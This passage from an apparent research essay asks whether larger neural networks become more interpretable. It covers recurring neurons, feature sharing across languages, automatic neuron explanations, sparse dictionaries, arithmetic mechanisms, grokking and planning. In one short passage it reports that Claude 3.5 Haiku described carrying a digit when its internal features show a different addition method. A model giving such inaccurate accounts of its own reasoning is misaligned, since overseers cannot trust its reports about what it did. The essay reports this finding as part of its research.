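| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of recurring neurons barely changed over most of training. The largest model in the table had 5,154 after 52 billion tokens and 5,178 after 300 billion, though it must have become better at predicting text. After only 2 billion tokens, it had 9,770. So the number seems to depend on how many neurons a model has rather than how good the model is, which doesn't fit well with the hypothesis that stronger models have simpler mechanisms.

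### The recurring neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues measured how selective neurons in language models are by looking at which tokens each neuron promotes. They compared the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, then computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest. For example, if a neuron's similarities to 50,000 tokens form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, raising ten of them to 0.5 increases the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 13.

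The average for recurring neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for the other neurons stayed near zero. For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. For larger vision models, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for recurring neurons and less often for the others. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge, but it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

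One recurring neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was highly selective for JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six languages by choosing the functions on which it was most active. It scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect selection and random choice scores 0.06. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer scored 0.09, although its most activating texts also looked like JavaScript. The first neuron was the most active of the recurring JavaScript neurons, so most recurring neurons may be less clean.

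The recurring neurons are also important for the model's predictions. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, setting 2,672 of them (about 7 per cent of the model's neurons) to zero damaged predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers.

It is less clear that any given neuron gets cleaner. Dravid and colleagues compare averages taken over a different set of neurons in each model. In larger models, a larger share of the recurring neurons respond to code and mathematics. If neurons for code are unusually selective, the average could rise even if a neuron for French names was no cleaner. Venkatesh's tests of factual recall have the same problem, since larger models looked simpler partly because each model had its own list of facts. A mutual match may also be harder to get among 2 million candidates than among 40,000, so the test could select only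 cleaner neurons in larger models.

The choice of sample can also hide the trend. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), which proposes inhibiting monosemantic neurons to bring out new abilities, compares model sizes by drawing 1,000 random neurons from each model. Given the shares in the table, these samples would include about 125 recurring neurons from the model with 70 million parameters and 53 from the one with 410 million. Each sample's average mostly reflects the other neurons, so the average could fall with scale even while the best neurons improve.

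This might explain some of the disagreement between researchers. Randomly chosen neurons are messier in a large model than in a small one, but researchers who look for the clearest neurons will find more of them in the large model, and those neurons will be clearer.

One exception is DINOv3, a family of vision models in which the number of recurring neurons doesn't rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training pushes the internal representations to keep some statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the neurons are organized. If so, the number of recurring neurons depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

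### Why the best neurons might improve while the rest do not

Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much the network's predictions benefit from representing each one cleanly, and assume that the importance of the feature with rank $r$ is

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$. In the neuron that represents it best, this is the variation that comes from the feature divided by the variation that comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of what the neuron does. The total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons, and making a feature cleaner helps less the cleaner it already is. The network therefore maximizes

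$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, or the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The value of a little more is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so $1 + s_r$ must be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

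and zero for every feature ranked below $r_0$. These scores add up to roughly a constant times $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

Separately trained networks learn much the same features but mix the less important ones differently, so a neuron should recur across them if one feature dominates it. If recurring neurons are those with an isolation score above some threshold, their number also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than the network grows because $\beta$ is greater than 1.

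Suppose $\beta$ is 2, the cutoff is at rank 100, and a neuron recurs if its score is at least 3. The 10th feature scores 99, the 50th scores 3, and the 100th scores 0, so there are 50 recurring neurons. With about four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to rank 200. The 10th feature then scores 399, the 50th scores 15, and the 100th scores 3, so there are 100 recurring neurons. The original 50 have also become cleaner. But if the number of features grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the number with no isolation grows from 900 to 3,800.

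The researchers assume that the number of features keeps growing at least as fast as the number of neurons. If it levelled off, a large enough network could give every feature its own neuron. They also don't measure $\beta$ directly. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply $\beta$ values between about 1.4 and 2, whereas Michaud and colleagues' estimate of how quickly skills become rarer would correspond to about 1.08 and predict an exponent of 0.92. Both could still be right if importance falls faster than frequency.

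More importantly for Olah's hypothesis, a feature in this theory stays the same at every network size. A larger network isolates the feature better but doesn't replace it with a better concept. So the theory fits his superposition explanation but leaves open whether weak models use poor heuristics.

### Stronger models share more features between languages

Translations provide some evidence that the concepts themselves improve. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which transcoder features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If the English and French versions each activate 300 features and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. For comparison,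 they did the same with unrelated paragraphs.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English and between Chinese and French, pairs that don't share an alphabet. A model can link some English and French words by their similar spellings without understanding them, but that doesn't work for Chinese. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the features at the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language.

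A shared feature counts as a simplification because the model needs to learn what follows from it only once, as with the facts about cheese. Sharing reduces the number of features less. Suppose a text activates 100 features in each of two languages. The two versions use about 167 different features in total if 20 per cent of them are shared, and about 143 if 40 per cent are. Doubling the overlap removes only about 14 per cent of the features, so most of the benefit must come from the connections between them.

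Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses some of these features to choose its answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. They don't report the same experiment on the smaller model.

Longer texts have a higher overlap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary results, considers two explanations. Features unrelated to the meaning might be inflating the score, or the model might represent the meaning more fully as it processes more of the text. To distinguish them, it compares the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences if they were translations, but less if they were unrelated. This suggests that the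 model represents the meaning more fully by the end of a paragraph, and that the score reflects meaning.

The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two models, Anthropic hasn't published the size of either, and they may have been trained on different amounts of Chinese. A model that reads Chinese badly can't activate the right features for a Chinese text, so the smaller model's low overlap could reflect poor Chinese rather than a messier internal mechanism. Testing this would require using only paragraphs that both models understand in both languages.

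*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests the related question of whether the written label for a feature still fits when a text changes language, script or wording. It found the same main pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. This is a reason for caution about a trend that rests on two models, although the amount of sharing could still differ between models with the same overall pattern.

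### Automatic explanations once got worse with size

The best-known evidence on the other side is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a GPT-2 neuron based on texts that activate it. A model then predicts the neuron's activations on other texts from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations. Of the explanations for 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000, or about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8.

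The method also worked worse on larger models. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

A neuron can score low because it is hard to interpret or because the explainer described it poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated several descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the best score. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, so with a single attempt it could easily have looked uninterpretable. The worst description mentioned technical information and official documentation, while the best described the neuron as responding to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab".

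Choi and colleagues used the method on all 458,752 neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about five times the size of the largest GPT-2. On the neurons that people also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Choi and colleagues trained their own model to make the predictions and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also studied only one model size. So their work shows that neurons in a fairly large model can have useful descriptions, but it doesn't show that scores have stopped declining with size.

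The scores also overstate the quality of some explanations. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 texts that most activated a neuron and on five random texts. Suppose a neuron responds only to capital cities but is described as responding to "places in Europe". Five random texts are unlikely to mention a European village, so the mistake would barely lower the score. GPT-4 explained neurons in the largest GPT-2 and scored its own explanations. Even the top-scoring 0.6 per cent were far from faithful when treated as predictions of when the neurons would activate.

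Given Dravid and colleagues' results, we would expect some of the decline even with a perfect explainer. Recurring neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, so an average over all neurons depends more on the polysemantic ones, which a single short sentence can't describe. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activating texts into groups and describes each group separately. The number of groups might be a better measure of a neuron's messiness than the score of a one-sentence description.

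Explaining features now costs little enough that it is practical to run the same explainer on every model in a family. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with an open model, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders should avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons by listing a model's features directly in a "dictionary". Larger models seem to need larger dictionaries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with a fixed number of features active at a time, a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and even the largest was incomplete.

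This is good evidence that total complexity rises with scale, but weaker evidence about how many features the model uses at once. If we apply the formula for specifying a circuit's edges to a dictionary, picking out 32 active features from 16,384 takes about 330 bits, and picking them out from 262,144 takes about 458. The larger dictionary has sixteen times as many features, but describing a single activation vector with it takes only 39 per cent more bits.

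Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several finer ones, so finding more features can reflect a more detailed description of the same model. A small dictionary misses some features altogether.

One way to compare models is to give them dictionaries of equal size. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does this for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, and their training aims for 10 to 150 features active at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features for each Qwen3 model it studies.

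But a dictionary of the same size is less adequate for a larger model. The residual stream of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model has 1,152 dimensions, so the smallest dictionary has 14 features per dimension. The 27-billion-parameter model has 5,376 dimensions, so a dictionary of that size has only three features per dimension. If the larger model's features looked vaguer, the dictionary might have merged several features into one.

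Rare features can also distort the comparison. In the 1-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues found that automatic explanations worked slightly better for features that activate less often. If a larger model has more rare features, its dictionary could score better on average even if no individual concept had become clearer.

### Can we read concepts more easily in larger models?

Researchers can also look for a specific feature instead of listing every one. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and uses it to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. If the probe works on new statements, the information lies along a single direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, 2023) reported that such a direction for truth emerges with scale in the Llama 2 models, and that probes trained on one kind of statement can work on others. A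 direction that works across topics looks more like a concept of truth than a collection of cues, as Olah's original idea predicts.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, used probes limited to a few neurons to search for over 100 features in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. Some features gained their own neuron as models grew, while others split into finer features or hardly changed.

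Both results need careful interpretation, because a probe can do better on a larger model even if the model's concepts are no cleaner. A larger model has longer vectors, which make it easier for a probe to fit its training data. In a model with 12,288 dimensions, like GPT-3, a probe can usually fit any labels on 12,288 training statements, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new statements counts. A larger model also knows more. If a small model has never learned that Bishkek is the capital of Kyrgyzstan, it can't represent that statement as true, however clean its concept of truth is. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use.

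### How clean parts affect a mechanism

Cleaner neurons can make a mechanism shorter by letting it detect the same concept with fewer parts. In the isolation model example, the 50th feature scored 3 in the smaller network and 15 in the larger one. Suppose a later component needs a score of 15 to tell reliably whether the feature is present. It can read one neuron in the larger network, but in the smaller one it would have to add up five neurons that score 3 each, assuming their interference is independent. Adding neurons raises the score because the signal grows faster than the interference.

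But a mechanism made entirely of clean parts can still be long. Each of the 512 terms in the two-level parity formula matches exactly one string, so none is polysemantic, yet the formula is far longer than the chain of XOR gates. A large model could likewise have a clean feature for every special case and no general rule.

Shared features don't guarantee a shared mechanism either. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in three languages. They identified 27 multilingual features, 20 of which were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs of what influenced the answer. The model has a common set of features for the task but relies on somewhat different parts of that set in each language.

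Neurons can also get cleaner while circuits stay the same size or grow. Tigges and colleagues measured circuit size by counting attention heads and MLPs, so an MLP counts as one component however clean its neurons are. A larger model might use fewer features for the same task even though its circuit has more heads.

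## Do stronger models replace heuristics with general procedures?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for general procedures because people already know a short one for addition. A child who knows the one-digit sums and how to carry can add numbers of any length. If stronger models replace heuristics with such procedures, a strong enough model should add in a similarly compact way.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

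On paper, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. We have to add the ones digits first because the tens digit depends on the carry.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

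The estimate replaces the carry. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. This method requires storing much less than memorising all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but it is less general than carrying, which repeats the same step for each extra digit. For three-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5, but over a range of nearly 2,000 instead of 200, unless the model also worked out the tens digit exactly.

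When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. The features that produced 95 were the same as before, so the description was wrong. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add.

The model also uses part of its addition mechanism on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 is active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model with separate heuristics might have needed another rule for journals, so this reuse is a simplification. But the experiment covers only one model, and a smaller one might reuse its addition features just as widely.

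### A bag of rules or a set of clocks?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied arithmetic in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. For each operation, only about 200 neurons per layer matter much, and 91 per cent of those follow rules that the researchers could identify. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, or on its last digit. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and together they give 158 the highest score.

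The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers, on average, from about 95 to 66 per cent, partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. The researchers also cite concurrent work on a model that uses many separate heuristics to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They argue that heuristics may be enough to identify every legal move in a board game. Finding them in arithmetic is more surprising, because no single heuristic is likely to work for all sums.

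In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a tidier mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers call the combined shape a helix. In the sum 36 + 59, for example, 36 is six tenths of a turn around the circle for 10, and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle for 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the position for 95.

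The circle for 100 would be enough for this sum if the model could read it precisely. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle for 10, so a small reading error matters much more.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers replaced the full vector for a number with a helix fit with only nine components. The full vector raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and the fit raised it by 7.21. The researchers could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, but they suspect the process involves trigonometric identities.

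The two accounts differ on whether the models have an algorithm, but they may describe many of the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 follows a rule and also detects a position on the circle for 5. Claude's paths are consistent with this overlap too, with the last digit represented on one circle and the rough size on another circle or along the line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but argue that these features are only part of the mechanism.

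It is hard to say how complex this mechanism is, because the idea behind it is simple but the model uses many neurons to carry it out. The helix needs only nine components, but Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of those in GPT-J, to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Their formula for the input to each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 in total. Even so, the model performed only about 75 per cent as well with the fitted inputs as with the real ones.

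### Does the method of adding change with size?

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and found similar mechanisms in all three. Llama 3 70B did not use carrying or any other single procedure. Of the three, its results were closest to those of Llama 3 8B, though the researchers suggest that its bag of heuristics may be more sophisticated.

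The same experiments included models of similar size but different capability. On sums of numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B was right 97 per cent of the time, Pythia 6.9B 30 per cent and GPT-J 23 per cent. All three used heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more heuristics on average than those it got right, but these heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Better arithmetic may therefore come from better-tuned rules rather than fewer rules. The study didn't measure which model's rules take longest to describe, so the stronger model's mechanism for addition could still be simpler.

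Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models of similar size, and they warn that models of other sizes may use other algorithms. The helix for the sum mattered least in Llama 3.1 8B, even though that model was the most accurate, at 98 per cent compared with 77 and 81 for the others. They suspect the helix mattered less in Llama because its MLPs have a different design.

The Gemma 2 models read numbers one digit at a time, so they might have more use for carrying than a model that reads numbers as whole tokens and doesn't receive the digits separately. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave the 2-billion-parameter version sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long, and ranked the model's connections by importance for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings fell into about five groups, such as sums of numbers with equal length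 and sums with the longer number first.

The schoolbook method would treat these groups almost identically. But Gemma's accuracy could change by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first, though the order doesn't affect the sum. All the groups shared some components, so the model seems to have a common core with different extra components for different kinds of problem, rather than five unrelated methods. Sun studied addition in detail only in this size of Gemma, so a larger one might be more consistent.

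### A network that switches from memory to a procedure

In one clear case, called grokking, a network replaces a complicated mechanism with a compact one as it gets better. The network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new examples right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers go from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on nearly all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent.

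The network had learned to add by rotation, much like the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied later. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles, and compares the result with every possible answer $c$. The score for an answer is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term is at its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the start.

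The network uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one of them, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five values are used with equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

This procedure takes much less information to describe than a memorised table. Recording the answers to the 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while picking five values of the frequency $k$ from the 56 that matter takes 22 bits, plus a description of the procedure. To confirm that the network used the procedure, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from its output, and performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved performance.

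The change was also more gradual than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the rotation procedure grew stronger while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers. In the middle phase it contained both solutions, so a description of its mechanism would have been longer than at the end. If language models go through anything similar, researchers who examined a model during the middle phase could conclude that it was becoming more complicated.

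### Why training can favour the procedure

The training of Nanda and colleagues' network included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this is what drives the switch. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its error by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small ones.

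Each example that a network memorises adds to the penalty on its parameters, while a general procedure incurs the same penalty however many examples there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising adds 1 unit per example and the procedure adds 1,500 units in total. Memorising then incurs the smaller penalty with 1,000 examples, but the procedure does with 3,831. Even with 3,831 examples, the network memorises first because memorising is faster to learn. The penalty then shifts its parameters towards the general procedure.

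The theory predicts that grokking is reversible. Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had learned modular addition perfectly, but on only a small part of the data. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so some networks should end up with intermediate accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 did.

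So the network became simpler, without changing size, because it had too much data to memorise efficiently. Larger language models are usually trained on more text, which could push them towards general procedures, but then the cause would be the text rather than the size. The theory also suggests that some tasks may have too few possible examples to ever reach the threshold. For example, there are only 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, and it may be more efficient for Claude to memorise them, as people do.

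An efficient circuit also isn't necessarily simple. The procedure for modular addition is both efficient and short, but another efficient circuit could have many parts, like the linear model that spread one weight over 100 features.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen grokking without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient solutions. They doubt that language models would show such a sharp switch. Modular addition has one efficient solution that is learned slowly and one inefficient solution that is learned quickly, with nothing in between, while predicting text needs many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

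The limited evidence from language models fits this. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia 6.9B from training step 23,000, when it first became reasonably good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The model built up its final heuristics gradually. At the checkpoints they examined, the heuristics that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the total contribution of heuristics, and they found no sign of a different mechanism that the model later dropped. But the model still got most arithmetic problems wrong at the end of training, so it may never have come close to switching to a general procedure.

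### Different procedures for the same sums

Even modular addition has more than one good solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives the rotation procedure the first of these names and describes a second procedure that some transformers learn instead. The difference lies in how the network combines the two angles. The clock multiplies their sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum. The pizza starts by adding the two points on the circle, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them:

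$$\cos wa + \cos wb = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

The last factor depends on half the angle of the sum, so the MLP still has to double that angle. The other factor depends on the difference between the numbers. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, this factor is close to zero, so the network gets almost no signal from that circle and has to rely on its other circles.

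Both procedures can add correctly, so competence doesn't determine the mechanism. A change in training settings can be enough to switch a network from one to the other. The number of circles can vary too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. For arithmetic modulo 113, that would be 56 frequencies for the MLP, compared with five in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. If two networks can differ this much and both solve the same task perfectly, a difference between one small and one large language model could easily have nothing to do with size.

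A mechanism can also look complicated because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime. Multiplying numbers in this way amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. An analysis in terms of exponents shows that the network uses few frequencies and that its neurons fall into clear groups. Looking for waves that suit addition had made the network seem to use every frequency at once, and so a messier method than the one for addition. Some of the heuristics in language models could likewise turn out to be parts of a procedure that nobody has recognised yet.

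### Planning ahead

Stronger models also do things that weaker ones don't. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Among the models in between, larger ones did better.

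In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active at "is" and helped produce "an". Switching off such features made the models less likely to produce "an" correctly, and making the features five times as strong corrected many of the cases the models had failed. These features were seldom active in the smallest models. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active when they failed than when they succeeded, while the largest had many active in both cases.

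This looks like an added mechanism. Always choosing "a" is about as simple as a rule can be, and it is usually right. A small model may even represent the noun without using it to choose the article. In a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". Here, the more capable model is more complex because the weaker one relied on a single crude rule rather than many heuristics.

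Rhyming takes planning further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the next line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted features for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

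The largest Qwen3 model in the planning study mostly used a method that takes less computation than Claude's. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. Changing the stored sound changed the rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, but the words before the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words had. Claude's method is more powerful and seems to need more parts, because it has to store a word and fit the rest of the line around it. The two models come from different companies, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

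The planning study also found that the mechanism for "a" and "an" is separate from the one for couplets. The study suggests that planning takes a lot of resources, so models learn it one kind of task at a time, and only after they have run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss. If so, a stronger model gains separate planning skills instead of one general ability to plan.

Other evidence that planning grows with size is harder to interpret. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict properties of a model's answer from its activations before it began to write. Within each of four model families, the predictions were better for larger models, but this did not hold across families. The study of Qwen3 argues that predicting a model's later output from its activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe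 could predict many of its later numbers, although the task needs no planning.

### Reasoning in several steps without writing them down

Claude finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports similar circuits in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a much weaker model. The circuits have a similar overall layout, but nobody has shown that they are equally simple. Still, the similarity suggests that stronger models don't need a new mechanism for every such task.

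Going from Dallas to Austin through Texas takes two steps, while a direct link takes one. The direct link is simpler for this prompt, but not across many prompts, because the two-step method lets the model store each fact about Texas once instead of once for every Texan city, as with the facts about cheese. So whether the two-step method counts as a simplification depends on whether the fixed task is one question or the whole set.

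The second step can also use the first one in a new way. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 by default make it more likely to output "9". Other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 to get 27. The model needs extra machinery to tell an intermediate result from a final answer, but it can add 4 and 5 the same way in both cases.

### Are language models just large collections of shallow circuits?

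Some researchers expect language models to remain a patchwork of heuristics however strong they get. They see a model as an enormous number of small circuits, each only a few steps deep, stored in superposition and combined as needed. On this view, a stronger model has more circuits and combines them better, but doesn't replace them with a few general procedures.

Language models may rely on heuristics rather than general procedures for two reasons. First, their depth limits how many steps they can carry out in sequence. Even GPT-3, with 96 layers, gets only 96 rounds of processing before it produces the next token. Second, each training update improves predictions on a particular batch of text, so training can immediately reinforce a rule that helps with a few examples. A general procedure may be of little use until most of it is in place. For example, a model computing whether a random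 string of bits has an odd number of 1s (its parity) does no better than guessing if it ignores even one bit.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a related claim about behaviour, that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, models should do much worse than people at chess with slightly changed rules. The theory is hard to test without knowing something about a model's mechanism, because the mechanism affects which tasks count as similar. A sum of two 30-digit numbers is similar to every other sum for a model that can carry, but it may be unlike anything in the training data for a model with a separate method for each length.

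Behavioural evidence on written planning gives the view some support. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates operational reasoning from the ability to explore many combinations of possible moves. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size (a coefficient of 4.34 on log parameter count), while exploration hardly changed (0.07). A model that had learned a general search procedure should presumably have improved at both. But these are test scores, and a model with the right procedure could still fail at a long search because it loses track.

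Shallow circuits can also carry out general procedures, though people who hold this view tend to treat the two as opposites. Nanda and colleagues' network has only one layer, yet its procedure works for every pair of numbers. Claude uses its feature for 6 plus 9, an entry in a lookup table, for sums, journal citations and astronomical measurements. A collection of shallow circuits can become simpler if more tasks share the same circuits.

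A model can also follow a general procedure by writing out its working. When adding two numbers, it can write down each digit and carry, then reuse its memorised one-digit sums for the next column. The written steps make up the general procedure, so the network only needs to be able to carry out one step at a time. Sun found that asking models to reason step by step can make them use more consistent circuits across different versions of a task. Models that rely on written reasoning may therefore get much better at arithmetic without learning a simpler internal method for addition.

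## Do image and game-playing models follow the predicted rise and fall?

Olah based his curve on image networks, so the clearest test of its rising part is whether better image networks are easier to interpret. The curve falls once models pass human performance, and chess programs are useful for testing that part because they have been stronger than any person for decades.

### From handwritten digits to InceptionV1

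A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits has one weight for each pixel and digit. For 28×28-pixel images, we can print the 784 weights for "0" as a picture showing where ink raises the score for that digit and where it lowers it. Adding a hidden layer makes the network harder to interpret, which is the drop on the left of Olah's curve, because each hidden neuron has its own picture, many of these look like noise, and the answer depends on all of them.

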